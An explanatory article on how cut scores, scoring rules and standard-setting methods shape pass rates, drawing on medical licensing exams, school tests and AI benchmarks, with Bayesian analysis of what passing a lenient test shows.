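# Interpreting high pass rates and compressed scores when the threshold for passing is low

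## What a pass rate is made of

A pass rate is the share of results on a test that reached a stated minimum score. Schools publish pass rates for their pupils, licensing boards for new doctors, and AI developers for their models. The minimum is also called a pass mark, passing score, or threshold, but testing specialists mostly call it a cut score. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie) describes cut scores as selected points on a score scale that determine whether a score is sufficient for some purpose.

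A 95% pass rate could mean that the candidates were strong or that almost anyone would have passed the test. To tell which, a reader needs to know who took the test, how the examiners scored it, and what the cut score was.

### Candidates, scoring and cut score

A pass rate depends on who takes the test, even when everything else stays the same. Step 2 CK is the clinical knowledge test in the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). According to USMLE's *Performance Data*, 98% of first-time candidates from US MD-granting schools passed it in 2024–25, compared with 90% of first-time candidates and 64% of repeat candidates from schools outside the United States. The cut score was the same for all of them. The overall pass rate that year was about 93%, which doesn't represent any of these groups well.

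The same answers can pass or fail depending on the scoring rule. Zieky and Perie give the example of a student who scores 20 in geometry, where the cut score is 26, and 36 in algebra, where it is 30. Under conjunctive scoring, which requires a pass in each part, the student fails. Under compensatory scoring, which lets strength in one part make up for weakness in another, the student passes, because the total of 56 equals the sum of the two cut scores. England's GCSEs, the examinations that pupils sit at about 16, are compensatory. Ofqual, the examinations regulator, said in *mythbusting 3 common misconceptions* (2017) that if examiners had required pupils to meet every criterion in the description of a grade C, the percentage reaching C or above would have been very low.

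Oklahoma provides an unusually clear example of a change in cut scores. In July 2024 a state commission approved lower cut scores for the reading and mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8, and the education department applied them to tests that pupils had already taken. KGOU's *Oklahoma’s education department quietly made changes that will cause big jumps* (2024) compared the results with an internal state analysis of the same tests under the old cut scores. Under the new cut scores, 51% of third graders counted as proficient in English, compared with 28% under the old ones. For fifth graders, the proportion was 59% rather than 26%.

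The department published the higher rates without announcing the change. The commission then restored the stricter scoring, and KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025) reports that the next year's third-grade reading rate was 27%. The published rate therefore fell from 51% to 27%, although it fell only from 28% to 27% when the stricter cut scores are applied to both years.

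The lower cut scores were not necessarily wrong. The state later hired outside evaluators, and in *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report*, Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues judged the process behind the 2024 cut scores acceptable, based on the limited documents they could obtain. The resulting proficiency rates were within the range of neighbouring states, but well above Oklahoma's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal test that allows comparison between states. In English, averaged over grades 4 and 8, the gap was 22 percentage points, while the average for the group of states compared was 15. The evaluators treated the choice between the stricter and the looser cut scores as a policy question. Zieky and Perie would agree, since they hold that there is no "true" cut score for even a perfect panel of judges to find.

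### The same candidates at three cut scores

The effect of the cut score is easy to calculate when scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Take a test with a mean score of 75 and a standard deviation of 10 (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean). The pass rate is then

1 − Φ((c − μ) / σ)

where c is the cut score, μ the mean, σ the standard deviation, and Φ(z) the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean. A cut score of 60 gives z = (60 − 75) / 10 = −1.5. About 6.7% of a bell curve lies below that point, so 93.3% of candidates pass.

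| Cut score | Distance from a mean of 75 | Pass rate with a mean of 75 | Pass rate with a mean of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.5 standard deviations below | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| 70 | 0.5 standard deviations below | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 80 | 0.5 standard deviations above | 30.9% | 50.0% |

With the mean at 75, raising the cut score lowers the pass rate from 93.3% to 30.9%, even though the candidates' knowledge hasn't changed. A mean of 85 with a cut score of 70 also gives a pass rate of 93.3%, so someone who knows only the pass rate cannot distinguish that stronger group from the original one.

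The last column shows what happens if every candidate improves by five points. With the cut score at 80, the pass rate rises by 19 percentage points. With the cut score at 60, it rises by a little over 4, because nearly everyone was already passing. When the cut score is low, the pass rate alone can therefore miss most of a real improvement.

Real score distributions follow the same pattern, though rarely this neatly. USMLE (2024) published the distribution of Step 2 CK scores for 69,661 first-time candidates from accredited US and Canadian medical schools. A cut score of 215 would have passed 98% of them, 230 would have passed 88%, 240 would have passed 74% and 250 would have passed 50%. A bell curve with the same mean (about 248) and standard deviation (15) predicts roughly 99%, 88%, 70% and 45%. These predictions are close at 215 and 230 but about four or five percentage points too low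 at 240 and 250.

The real cut score has also moved slightly, from 214 to 218, as USMLE announced in *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025). In the group above, 2% scored below 215 and 4% below 220. At most about three more candidates in every hundred would therefore have failed under the new cut score, compared with around ten for a four-point rise in the middle of the distribution.

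USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) gives a mean of 250 for recent first-time candidates, which puts a cut score of 218 about two standard deviations below the mean. That is low relative to these candidates, but it may not be lenient. A cut score is lenient if many candidates who lack the required competence would still reach it. These candidates had already been selected for medical school and completed much of its training, and if nearly all of them were competent, a sound test would pass nearly all of them. The score distribution shows how far the cut score is from the average candidate, but not what someone who scores 218 can do for a patient. Determining that requires other evidence, such as the judgments of the expert panels that recommend cut scores.

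### Candidate pass rates and item pass rates

The rates above are all candidate pass rates, meaning the share of the people, papers or systems tested that reach the cut score. Published results for AI systems are often item pass rates, the share of tasks or questions that one system passes. The two can differ widely on the same test. If every pupil in a class answers between 60 and 70 of 100 questions correctly and the cut score is 55, the candidate pass rate is 100%, yet no pupil has an item pass rate above 70%. An AI system that scored 95% on a professional examination has therefore achieved something quite different from a graduating class of which 95% passed, and the system's result would usually be more impressive.

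An AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare systems, often involves two cut scores. One is the score a system needs to pass a given task. The other is the number of tasks it must pass to be considered good enough for some purpose. The task-level cut score goes unnoticed on a multiple-choice test, where each answer is either right or wrong, but it matters when a task can be partly done.

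Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks, with ten automatic checks on each program. A system writes 40 programs that meet all ten checks, 30 that meet eight, 20 that meet six and 10 that meet three. If a task counts as passed only when the program meets all ten checks, the item pass rate is 40%. If eight checks are enough, it is 70%, and if six are enough, it is 90%. A company that requires a pass rate of at least 75% would buy the system under the six-check rule but not under the other two, even though the programs are the same. Changing the required pass rate can also reverse the decision. Lowering it to 65% would lead the company to buy under the eight-check rule, and raising it to 95% would stop it from buying under the six-check rule.

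A benchmark can appear strict while grading each task leniently. A required pass rate of 90% may be a low standard if half-finished work counts as a pass on each task. Conversely, a system with an item pass rate of 40% under an all-or-nothing rule may have done most of the work on most of the tasks. Some benchmarks set no system-level cut score, and readers then supply their own, often without noticing.

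### Fixing a cut score by performance or by rank

Experts set a criterion-referenced cut score by deciding what a minimally competent candidate should be able to do and translating that into a score. Everyone who reaches that score passes, however many do. The USMLE, for example, sets the required level of proficiency before candidates sit the examination, and each candidate's score depends only on their own performance.

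A norm-referenced cut score depends on how candidates compare with one another, and its simplest form is a quota. CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded* reports a May 2026 vote to limit A grades in each undergraduate course to 20% of students plus four, starting in autumn 2027. The boundary below an A works like a cut score, although an A is not a pass mark. A course of 20 students may award up to eight A's (40%), and a course of 200 up to 44 (22%).

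Under a strict quota, the pass rate does not reflect how good the candidates are. In the earlier example of a test with a mean of 75, passing the top 69.1% puts the cut score at 70. If every candidate improves by five points, the cut score moves to 75 and the pass rate stays at 69.1%. If the board had instead fixed the cut score at 70 as a required level of performance, the pass rate would have risen to 84.1%. A quota does, however, protect against drift caused by easier questions or more lenient marking.

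*Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), by student editors at The Harvard Crimson, objects that the university has confused a common grading standard with a common grading distribution. In Mathematics 55, an advanced course whose students arrive with substantial preparation, a student could do work that would earn an A in almost any other setting and still fall outside the quota. The objection is sound if an A is meant to certify a level of work, but it has less force if an A is meant to identify the best students in a class.

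Many cut scores fall between these two types. EdTech Books' *Developing Criteria and Setting Cut Scores* describes a common practice of testing a representative group and setting the cut score between half a standard deviation and one standard deviation below the group's mean. Roughly 70% to 84% of that group then passes. If the mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 12 points, the cut score falls between 48% and 54%. If the examiners then keep the cut score fixed, the pass rate becomes informative again, because later candidates can all pass or all fail.

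Even experts who work only from a description of competence draw on some idea of what people can usually do. Zieky and Perie say that all cut scores ultimately rest on norms, and point out that nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes to count as proficient in physical education. That seems right, but how to read a pass rate still depends on whether the cut score moves when the current candidates get better or worse.

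### Compression, ceilings and lenient raters

Score compression is the bunching of scores in a narrow part of the scale, so that differences between candidates are small relative to the measurement error. Step 2 CK scores can run from 1 to 300, but the middle half of first-time candidates in the 2021–24 data scored between 240 and 259. USMLE advises that two candidates probably differ in proficiency if their scores are about 16 points apart or more, and few pairs within that middle half are that far apart. This does little harm to the exam's main purpose, which is to separate passes from fails at 218, but it matters more to a hospital trying to rank applicants.

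Compression also pushes pass rates towards 0% or 100%. Halving the standard deviation in the worked example from 10 to 5, with the mean still at 75, raises the pass rate at a cut score of 60 from 93.3% to 99.9% and lowers the pass rate at a cut score of 80 from 30.9% to 15.9%.

A ceiling effect is a compression of scores at the top of the scale that occurs when a test has too few hard items to separate strong candidates. If a class of ten-year-olds and a class of mathematics undergraduates are both given twenty single-digit sums, most people in both classes will score 19 or 20, even though the undergraduates know far more mathematics.

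Rater leniency is the tendency of judges to give better scores than the scale's own descriptions warrant. Harvard's student handbook defines an A as work of "extraordinary distinction", according to College News' *Harvard Faculty Votes to Cap A’s, Tackles Grade Inflation Crisis*. Yet A's made up 60% of undergraduate grades in 2025, up from 20% in 2005, according to a count cited by CBS News. Rinard (2026), a faculty member, reports in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s* that the share in philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% last year. A rising share of A's does not prove leniency by itself, since students may have improved. But it is hard to see how most work could be extraordinary, and College News reports that nearly all faculty saw a mismatch between the grades and the quality of the work.

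Lenient marking has the same effect on a pass rate as a lower cut score, but it is harder to spot because the published cut score doesn't change. If markers add ten points to every paper in the worked example, a cut score of 70 passes everyone who would otherwise have passed at 60, and the pass rate rises from 69.1% to 93.3%.

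## How panels set cut scores

Standard setting is a documented procedure for setting a cut score, using either a panel's judgments or past results. The panelists are usually teachers or practitioners of the subject, and Zieky and Perie recommend having 10 to 15 of them. The panel recommends a cut score, but a licensing board or education department decides whether to adopt it and may raise or lower it for policy reasons.

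### The borderline candidate

Most procedures depend on the borderline candidate, an imagined or observed person who is just competent enough to pass. Leo Nedelsky, who published one of the first methods in 1954, called this person the "F-D student", on the line between a failing F and a barely passing D. Judges need to consider this person because knowing what a typical good candidate can do doesn't tell them how much less is still acceptable.

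Panels can describe the borderline candidate in more or less demanding terms. For a Korean licensing examination discussed below, the judges pictured a radiological technologist with one day's experience since getting a licence. A panel that pictured someone with a year's experience would presumably have expected more correct answers and set a higher cut score.

The methods differ mainly in how judges turn their picture of a borderline candidate into a number. In many methods, the cut score is the score judges expect a borderline candidate to get. Zieky and Perie point out that even if the judges get this right, about half of borderline candidates will fail, because people score a little above or below their usual level on any given day.

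### Angoff's method

In 1971, William Angoff described the most widely used method. For each question, each judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. Judges who find probabilities awkward can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums across all the judges is the cut score. For an essay marked out of six, judges estimate borderline candidates' average mark instead.

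Suppose a test has five questions, and the panel's average estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The expected score is

0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.5 out of 5, or 70%.

Now suppose the panel had a weaker candidate in mind, so that every estimate comes out 0.1 lower:

0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 3.0 out of 5, or 60%.

The questions and the procedure are the same, but the test is easier to pass. In the earlier bell-curve example, the same drop raised the pass rate from 69.1% to 93.3%. Someone who sees only the published cut score can't tell whether the judges pictured a person who is safe to practise or one who would have barely passed last year's examination.

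Many panels repeat the ratings after a discussion. In *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek gives an example with 13 judges and ten questions. The judges' individual cut scores ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, with a final average of 73.8%, or 7.38 questions. Test takers can only get a whole number of questions right, so Cizek rounds this up to 8, for a cut score of 80%. Rounding down would have made it 70%. Rounding matters less on longer tests, but on a ten-question test it matters more than most of the disagreement between the judges.

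#### The yes/no form

Angoff's main text proposed a simpler method, in which each judge says whether a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly, and the number of yeses is that judge's cut score. The version with probabilities appeared in a footnote.

This form is easier to use, but it rounds every probability to 0 or 1. With estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, a consistent judge would say yes to the first four questions and could go either way on the fifth. The cut score would then be 80% or 100%, rather than 70%. On a hard test where the borderline candidate had a 0.4 chance on every question, the same judge would say no to every question, and the cut score would be zero. Disagreement between judges will reduce some of this rounding error, since a question near 0.5 will get some yeses and some noes.

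Evidence is mixed on whether the rounding matters in practice. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, reviews one experiment in which the two forms produced essentially the same cut score, although the judges had used the percentage form just before. In another, judges found the yes/no form easier, but the cut scores they set with it were less stable from round to round and changed more when they saw data on real candidates.

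Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, report a large shift of this kind. Fourteen doctors judged the 320 questions of the 2022 Korean Medical Licensing Examination in five rounds, and their cut score fell from 217 to 198. This raised the pass rate among the 3,305 people who had taken the examination from 88.2% to 95.1%. Rounding may have inflated the initial cut score, but between rounds the judges also discussed the questions, saw one another's votes and learned what pass rate their cut score would produce. The study could not separate these influences.

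#### How well judges estimate

Angoff's method works only if judges can predict how a borderline candidate would perform. Ricker describes one study in which the average gap between estimated and actual success rates was only 0.03, and others in which judges did poorly. In one of the latter, teachers predicted the performance of the whole class better than that of its borderline members, but weren't especially good at either.

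In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023) checked whether each judge's estimates were consistent with one another. Eight clinical academics at the University of Nottingham rated a 90-question test taken by 358 final-year medical students. The researchers worked out the ability level implied by each judge's total, then calculated the chance that a student at that level would answer each question correctly. The judges' estimates differed from these probabilities by 0.14 on average. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when a judge adds up the estimates. The researchers considered the judges fairly consistent overall.

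Judges' errors don't cancel out when they run in the same direction. Tavakol and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges overestimated students' performance on hard questions and underestimated it on easy ones. If that pattern is general, a panel will tend to set the cut score too low on an easy test, and a high pass rate will be harder to interpret because both the easy questions and the low cut score raise it.

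In 1993 a US National Academy of Education report called Angoff's method "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that the National Assessment of Educational Progress stop using it. According to Cizek's summary, the reasoning was that judges may be unable to form an idea of the borderline candidate and keep it in mind through a long session. The method survived partly because its defenders could find no alternative that was as simple and as thoroughly studied.

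### Ebel and Bookmark

In Robert Ebel's method, published in 1972, each judge labels every question as easy, medium or hard, and as essential, important, acceptable or questionable, which produces up to 12 groups. The judge then estimates what percentage of the questions in each group a borderline candidate would answer correctly, multiplies each percentage by the number of questions in the group, and adds up the results.

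In Cizek's worked example, five judges each sort 100 questions, making 500 placements. They expect a borderline candidate to correctly answer all of the easy essential questions, 90% of the easy important ones, 70% of the medium important ones, and so on down to 30% of the hard questionable ones. The weighted average is 75.26%. The judges labelled questions as questionable 22 times, and Cizek notes that it isn't clear why a question of doubtful relevance should be on the test at all.

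The Bookmark method dates from 1996 and became popular for American school tests. The organisers use results from real candidates to arrange the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through it and places a bookmark where a borderline candidate's probability of answering correctly would fall below a set level, usually 0.67.

The cut score can be higher than the number of questions before the bookmark. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, illustrate this with a 50-point reading test for 11-year-olds in Great Britain. Twelve judges placed bookmarks for the minimal level of achievement, and none went beyond the sixth page of the booklet, yet the cut score was 15.25 points. A pupil with a two-in-three chance of answering the sixth question correctly will also get some of the later, harder questions right, and the cut score has to include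 those points.

To make this conversion, the organisers need a statistical model that puts the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates on one scale. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the candidate's ability and b the difficulty of the question. Setting P to 0.67 and solving for θ gives θ = b + 0.708. The borderline candidate's ability is therefore 0.708 units above the difficulty of the bookmarked question, and the organisers calculate the score that someone of that ability would be expected to get on the whole test.

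If the organisers used a probability of 0.50 instead, θ would equal b, and the same bookmarks would give a lower cut score. In principle, judges who look for a 50% chance should place their bookmarks further into the booklet and cancel out the difference. Cizek and colleagues leave open whether judges can apply one probability more accurately than another. If judges just mark the place where the questions start to look difficult, the organisers' choice of probability can make the test stricter or more lenient without the panel intending it.

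### Judging candidates instead of questions

Some methods don't require judges to predict how an imaginary person would answer. In the borderline group method, judges who know the candidates' work pick out those whose skills are neither clearly adequate nor clearly inadequate. The cut score is that group's median score. The method is working well if the group's scores are close together. A wide spread may mean that the judges used different standards or considered qualities that the test doesn't measure. Judges also tend to put candidates they don't know well into the borderline group, which can raise or lower the cut score.

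Borderline candidates are usually few, so a median based on them alone can be unstable. Borderline regression, which is common in practical examinations for medical students, uses data from all the candidates. At each task, the examiner fills in a detailed mark sheet and separately gives an overall rating, such as fail, borderline, pass or good. An analyst then fits a straight line that predicts the mark from the rating, and the cut score is the predicted mark for a borderline rating. If the ratings run from 0 for a fail to 3 for good, and the fitted line is 45 + 10 × rating, a borderline rating of 1 gives a cut score of 55. The method assumes that the relation between marks and ratings is close to a straight line.

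In the contrasting groups method, judges divide candidates into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores. The organisers then calculate the share of candidates at each score whom the judges considered qualified, and smooth out irregularities. Suppose the share is 30% among candidates scoring 60 to 64, 50% among those scoring 65 to 69, and 70% among those scoring 70 to 74. The cut score is usually set where the share reaches 50%, here about 67. A panel can choose a different share if it considers passing an unqualified candidate worse than failing a qualified one, or the reverse.

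Zieky and Perie prefer contrasting groups where judges can observe real performance, because it is the only one of these methods that lets the organisers estimate how often each kind of mistake will happen. They suggest aiming for at least 100 candidates in each group. One weakness is that the share of qualified people at a given score depends on who took the test. In a strong year, more of the candidates who score 62 will be qualified people who underperformed. This lowers the 50% point, and a board that keeps the resulting cut score will be too lenient towards a weaker group later.

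### Hofstee and Cohen

Willem Hofstee's 1983 method is a compromise between judging the content and looking at how many people fail. Each judge states the lowest cut score that would be acceptable even if everyone failed, the highest that would be acceptable even if everyone passed, and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. The organisers average each of these four answers across the panel.

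They then draw a graph with possible cut scores along the bottom and failure rates up the side. A rising curve shows how many candidates would fail at each cut score. A straight line runs from the point for the lowest cut score and highest failure rate down to the point for the highest cut score and lowest failure rate. The cut score is where the line crosses the curve.

Before they began their yes/no judgments, the doctors in the study by Kim and colleagues said, on average, that they would accept a cut score between 61.4% and 70.4% and a failure rate between 3.43% and 11.3%. The line drawn from these limits crossed the curve of failure rates at a cut score of 65.0%, or 208 of the 320 questions, where 7.92% of candidates would have failed. If candidates do much better or worse than the judges expected, the line may miss the curve, and the method then gives no cut score.

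Cohen's method, which takes its name from Janke Cohen-Schotanus, needs no panel. It uses the best candidates as a reference point, on the assumption that they have learned about as much as the course could teach them. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, give the formula as

cut score = cN + 0.60 × (N* − cN)

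where N is the number of questions, c the chance of guessing one correctly, and N* the score of the student at the 95th percentile. The cut score is therefore 60% of the way from pure guessing to a top student's score.

On a test of 120 questions with four options each, guessing yields an average score of 30. If the student at the 95th percentile scores 110, the cut score is 30 + 0.60 × 80 = 78, or 65%. If the examiners write a harder test and that student scores only 100, the cut score falls to 72, or 60%. Like a quota, this method protects students from an unusually hard test, but it also lowers the cut score when the best students know less. The 0.60 is itself a convention, so the method still depends on judgment.

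### The same examination under different methods

Since the methods use different information, they could give different results for the same candidates. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*. Six professors applied four methods in one day to the 250 questions of the December 2016 examination. The table shows the results alongside those for the Korean medical examination and for a 2026 study at a medical school in Dubai.

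| Examination | Method | Cut score (% of marks) | Candidate pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean radiological technologists | Angoff | 71.27 | 63.0% |
| | Bookmark | 64.49 | 77.4% |
| | Ebel | 62.2 | 79.7% |
| | Hofstee | 62 | 79.7% |
| Korean doctors | Yes/no Angoff, first round | 67.8 | 88.2% |
| | Yes/no Angoff, fifth round | 61.9 | 95.1% |
| | Hofstee, second attempt | 63.8 | 93.3% |
| | Existing legal minimum | 60 | 96.6% |
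| Dubai medical students | Angoff, faculty | 64.67 | 71.2% |
| | Angoff, language models | 64.48 | 71.2% |
| | Cohen | 68.20 | 64.4% |

Of the 2,622 radiological technologists, 438 would have failed under Angoff and passed under Ebel or Hofstee. The judges, the examination and the description of the borderline candidate were the same, so the difference came from the methods and how the panel applied them.

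Park and colleagues attribute the high Angoff figure to the judges' lack of data on how hard the questions had proved. They also note that the examination's legal cut score is 60% and that question writers have that number in mind. The Ebel and Hofstee methods gave cut scores close to 60%, but this is weak support for the legal cut score because the judges were national examiners and would have known it. The panel also spent much longer on Angoff and Ebel than on the other methods, with 40 minutes for Bookmark and 30 for Hofstee.

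The researchers recommend setting the cut score with either the Ebel method or the Angoff method with performance data, then checking it against the range that judges accept in Hofstee's method. In their study that range was 52.83% to 70%, so the Angoff cut score would have failed the check as too high.

The Dubai comparison requires more care because Kassab and colleagues report lowering every cut score by one standard error of measurement before deciding which of their 73 second-year students passed. The standard error of measurement is the typical amount by which a person's score would vary between equivalent tests, here 4.46 percentage points. This adjustment lowered the faculty's Angoff cut score from 69.13% to 64.67%.

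The Cohen figure doesn't fit this account. Even if the student at the 95th percentile had answered all 120 questions correctly, the formula would have given 30 + 0.60 × 90 = 84, or 70%. Lowering that by 4.46 points leaves 65.5% at most, but the published figure is 68.20%. The researchers seem to have lowered the Angoff cut scores but not the Cohen one. If so, Cohen was not really the stricter method, because the original Angoff cut score of 69.13% was higher than 68.20% and could have passed no more than the 64.4% who passed under Cohen.

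### Language models as judges

The Dubai study mainly tested whether AI language models could replace Angoff judges. Kassab and colleagues gave ten faculty members two hours of training, the correct answers, and the students' previous grade averages. They gave five language models (versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Claude) the same answers and grade averages, along with a presentation explaining the method, and told each model to act as a faculty expert.

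The models' average cut score was 68.94%, 0.19 points below the faculty's 69.13%. After the adjustment for measurement error, the same 52 students passed under both. The models' individual cut scores varied less, ranging from 66.18% to 72.15%, while the faculty's ranged from 59.23% to 81.21%.

The two averages must be close partly by luck. Because faculty members differed so much, the researchers estimate the error in the faculty's average at 2.33 points, so the average of a second panel of ten similar teachers could easily have differed from the first by two or three points. Using the median instead of the mean would also change the faculty's result by more than the gap between teachers and models. Three strict judges pulled the faculty's mean up, and the median of the ten would have been about 67.2%.

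Agreement with the faculty is limited evidence that the models' cut scores are right, because nobody checked whether the students just above the faculty's cut score were competent. Both groups also saw the same grade averages, which may have steered them towards the same answer. Kassab and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison without the averages. The models' agreement with one another is also limited evidence, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The researchers ran each model only once, so they couldn't tell how much its answers would vary.

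The models' estimates followed the actual difficulty of the questions somewhat better than the faculty's did, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.44 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). But the researchers didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance, and they measured difficulty for the whole class, whereas an Angoff judge is supposed to predict how borderline students will do. For now, the study supports using language models as a cheap check on a panel's figure, but not letting them set a cut score on their own, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

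### Are cut scores arbitrary?

Gene Glass, an education researcher, argued in 1978 that all of these procedures were either openly arbitrary or built on arbitrary premises. Cizek quotes him calling the decisions "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". If Glass was right, a pass rate reflects little more than the preferences of whoever set the cut score.

James Popham and others replied the same year. As Cizek summarises it, they argued that a decision can depend on judgment without being capricious. A court's sentence also depends on judgment, but it isn't random if the judge hears the evidence and follows the rules.

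Ronald Hambleton, who also defended cut scores in that debate, later listed the steps of a sound procedure, which Cizek and colleagues reproduce. He advised organisers to recruit a large, representative panel, describe each level of performance, train the judges, give them feedback and time to reconsider, and document everything. Michael Kane distinguished the performance standard, the level of competence needed for a purpose, from the passing score, the point on the scale meant to represent it. People can argue about whether the standard is high enough, and separately about whether the score matches it.

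The Korean radiological study is good evidence for Glass's argument. The performance standard stayed fixed, but the passing score differed by more than nine percentage points between methods. That is well beyond measurement error, which is about three points (one standard error) for someone scoring around 70% on 250 questions. The 22-point spread among the Dubai teachers also supports his argument.

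Other evidence favours Popham. Ricker cites results that capricious judges would not produce: in a comparison of seven methods, all the cut scores fell within one standard error of measurement of each other, and in other studies, different panels judging the same questions in different years made similar estimates. The radiological study also did not follow all of Hambleton's steps, as it had six judges and no performance data for the Angoff ratings. In the Korean medical study, which had 14 judges and several rounds, the final yes/no Angoff and Hofstee cut scores were less than two percentage points apart, although the same people produced both and had discussed the questions in between.

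Repeatable judgments can still be wrong, since a panel that always pictures too weak a candidate will be consistently lenient. The measurement specialist Robert Brennan, whom Tavakol and colleagues quote, saw little reason to expect different methods to agree. He may be right, but a board would still have four cut scores and no reason to choose one of them, which is close to Glass's complaint.

Kane's distinction helps only if the panel can describe the performance standard without mentioning the test. The Korean description, a technologist one day into the job, at least refers to the work. The Dubai judges used a definition of the borderline student as someone who knows enough for a "borderline pass" but struggles to score above the cut-off. This is circular, because it relies on the cut-off the judges were trying to set. They probably used the grade averages to identify the borderline student,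 in which case their cut score partly reflects how earlier examiners had graded the same students.

On balance, Glass was right that no procedure removes the choice of how much competence is enough, and the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of judges. Popham's reply holds for panels that follow a careful procedure, because outsiders can examine their choices. Korea's existing cut score for doctors, by contrast, is 60% of the marks, which Kim and colleagues describe as a convention that regulations preserve and that has no grounding in measurement. The panel's final cut score of 198 was only six questions higher than the legal 192 and would have failed about 50 more of the 3,305 candidates. But a critic who thinks 198 is too lenient can see that the same panel began at 217 and ask what changed the judges' minds.

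## What a pass shows when the cut score is low

What a pass shows about a candidate depends on two probabilities: s, the chance that a competent candidate passes, and f, the chance that an incompetent one does. Anyone interpreting a pass has to consider both, even when a panel has documented how it chose the cut score. A lenient cut score makes f high.

Suppose half of 200 candidates are competent, and the cut score is low enough that 99% of the competent candidates and 80% of the incompetent ones pass. Then 99 competent and 80 incompetent candidates pass, so someone who passed has a 99 in 179 chance of being competent, or 55%, compared with 50% before the test. Only one of the 21 candidates who fail is competent, so a fail lowers the chance to about 5%.

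Now suppose the examiners raise the cut score, so that 80% of the competent candidates and 10% of the incompetent ones pass. A pass then raises the chance of competence to 80 in 90, or 89%. A fail lowers it only to 20 in 110, or 18%, because more competent candidates now fail.

### The likelihood ratio of a pass and a fail

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, extends this to any starting point. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1:

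odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result for a competent candidate divided by its probability for an incompetent one. It equals s / f for a pass and (1 − s) / (1 − f) for a fail. With the lenient cut score, the ratios are 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.24 for a pass and 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 for a fail. With the stricter one, they are 8 and 0.22.

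| Chance of competence before the test | After a lenient pass | After a lenient fail | After a strict pass | After a strict fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.6% | 47% | 2% |
| 50% | 55% | 5% | 89% | 18% |
| 90% | 92% | 31% | 99% | 67% |

*Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004), a statistics note for doctors, gives a rule of thumb that ratios above 10 or below 0.1 are strong evidence in most circumstances. By that rule, failing a lenient test is strong evidence of incompetence, but passing one is almost no evidence of competence. Passing more of the competent candidates wouldn't help much, because s cannot exceed 1 and so the ratio for a pass cannot exceed 1 / f. If 80% of incompetent candidates pass, that ratio is at most 1.25. For it to reach 10, no more than 10% of them can pass.

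Deeks and Altman's example works like a test with a very strict cut score. Of 148 patients with obstructive airway disease, 42 had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for more than 40 years, compared with 2 of 144 people without the disease. That history has a likelihood ratio of about 20, which raises a 10% chance of disease to 69%. Having smoked less has a ratio of 0.73, so it hardly changes the doctor's estimate.

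Reducing scores to two categories can discard useful information. In the example with 200 candidates, 89 reach the lenient cut score but would miss the stricter one, and only 19 of those are competent. A candidate in that range therefore has a 21% chance of being competent, well below the 50% chance before the test. A bare pass on a lenient test can thus be evidence against competence, but an employer who sees only the word "pass" can't tell whether the candidate barely passed.

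The stricter cut score works well here because 70 of the 100 incompetent candidates score between the two cut scores. It helps less when the two groups' scores overlap more. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, and the lenient cut score still passed 99% of competent and 80% of incompetent candidates, a cut score that passed 80% of competent candidates would also pass 26% of incompetent ones. A pass would then raise an even chance that a candidate is competent to 75%, rather than 89%.

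A classic result from hiring shows the same pattern when only the cut score changes. Taylor and Russell (1939) considered a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with success at work, for jobs in which half of the current employees succeed. An employer who hires only the top-scoring tenth of applicants gets a success rate of 84%. On the same assumptions, the lowest-scoring tenth would succeed 16% of the time, so an employer who rejects only that tenth gets a success rate of about 54%. The test is the same in both cases, but passing it in the second shows only that the applicant wasn't among the lowest scorers.

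People often miss this because they confuse the chance that a competent person passes with the chance that a person who passed is competent. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen observed in 1955 that their colleagues made the same mistake with diagnostic signs. On the lenient test, a competent person has a 99% chance of passing, but the chance that a person who passed is competent could be 12%, 55% or 92%, depending on who took the test.

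### Screening and certification

A lenient test suits screening, which removes clearly unsuitable people so that the rest can be examined more closely. In the example, it rejects 20 incompetent candidates and only one competent one. Passing the other 80 incompetent candidates does limited harm if a harder test follows. AI developers use the same logic in rule-out tests. These are easy tests of a dangerous capability, and developers take a low score to mean that the capability is absent.

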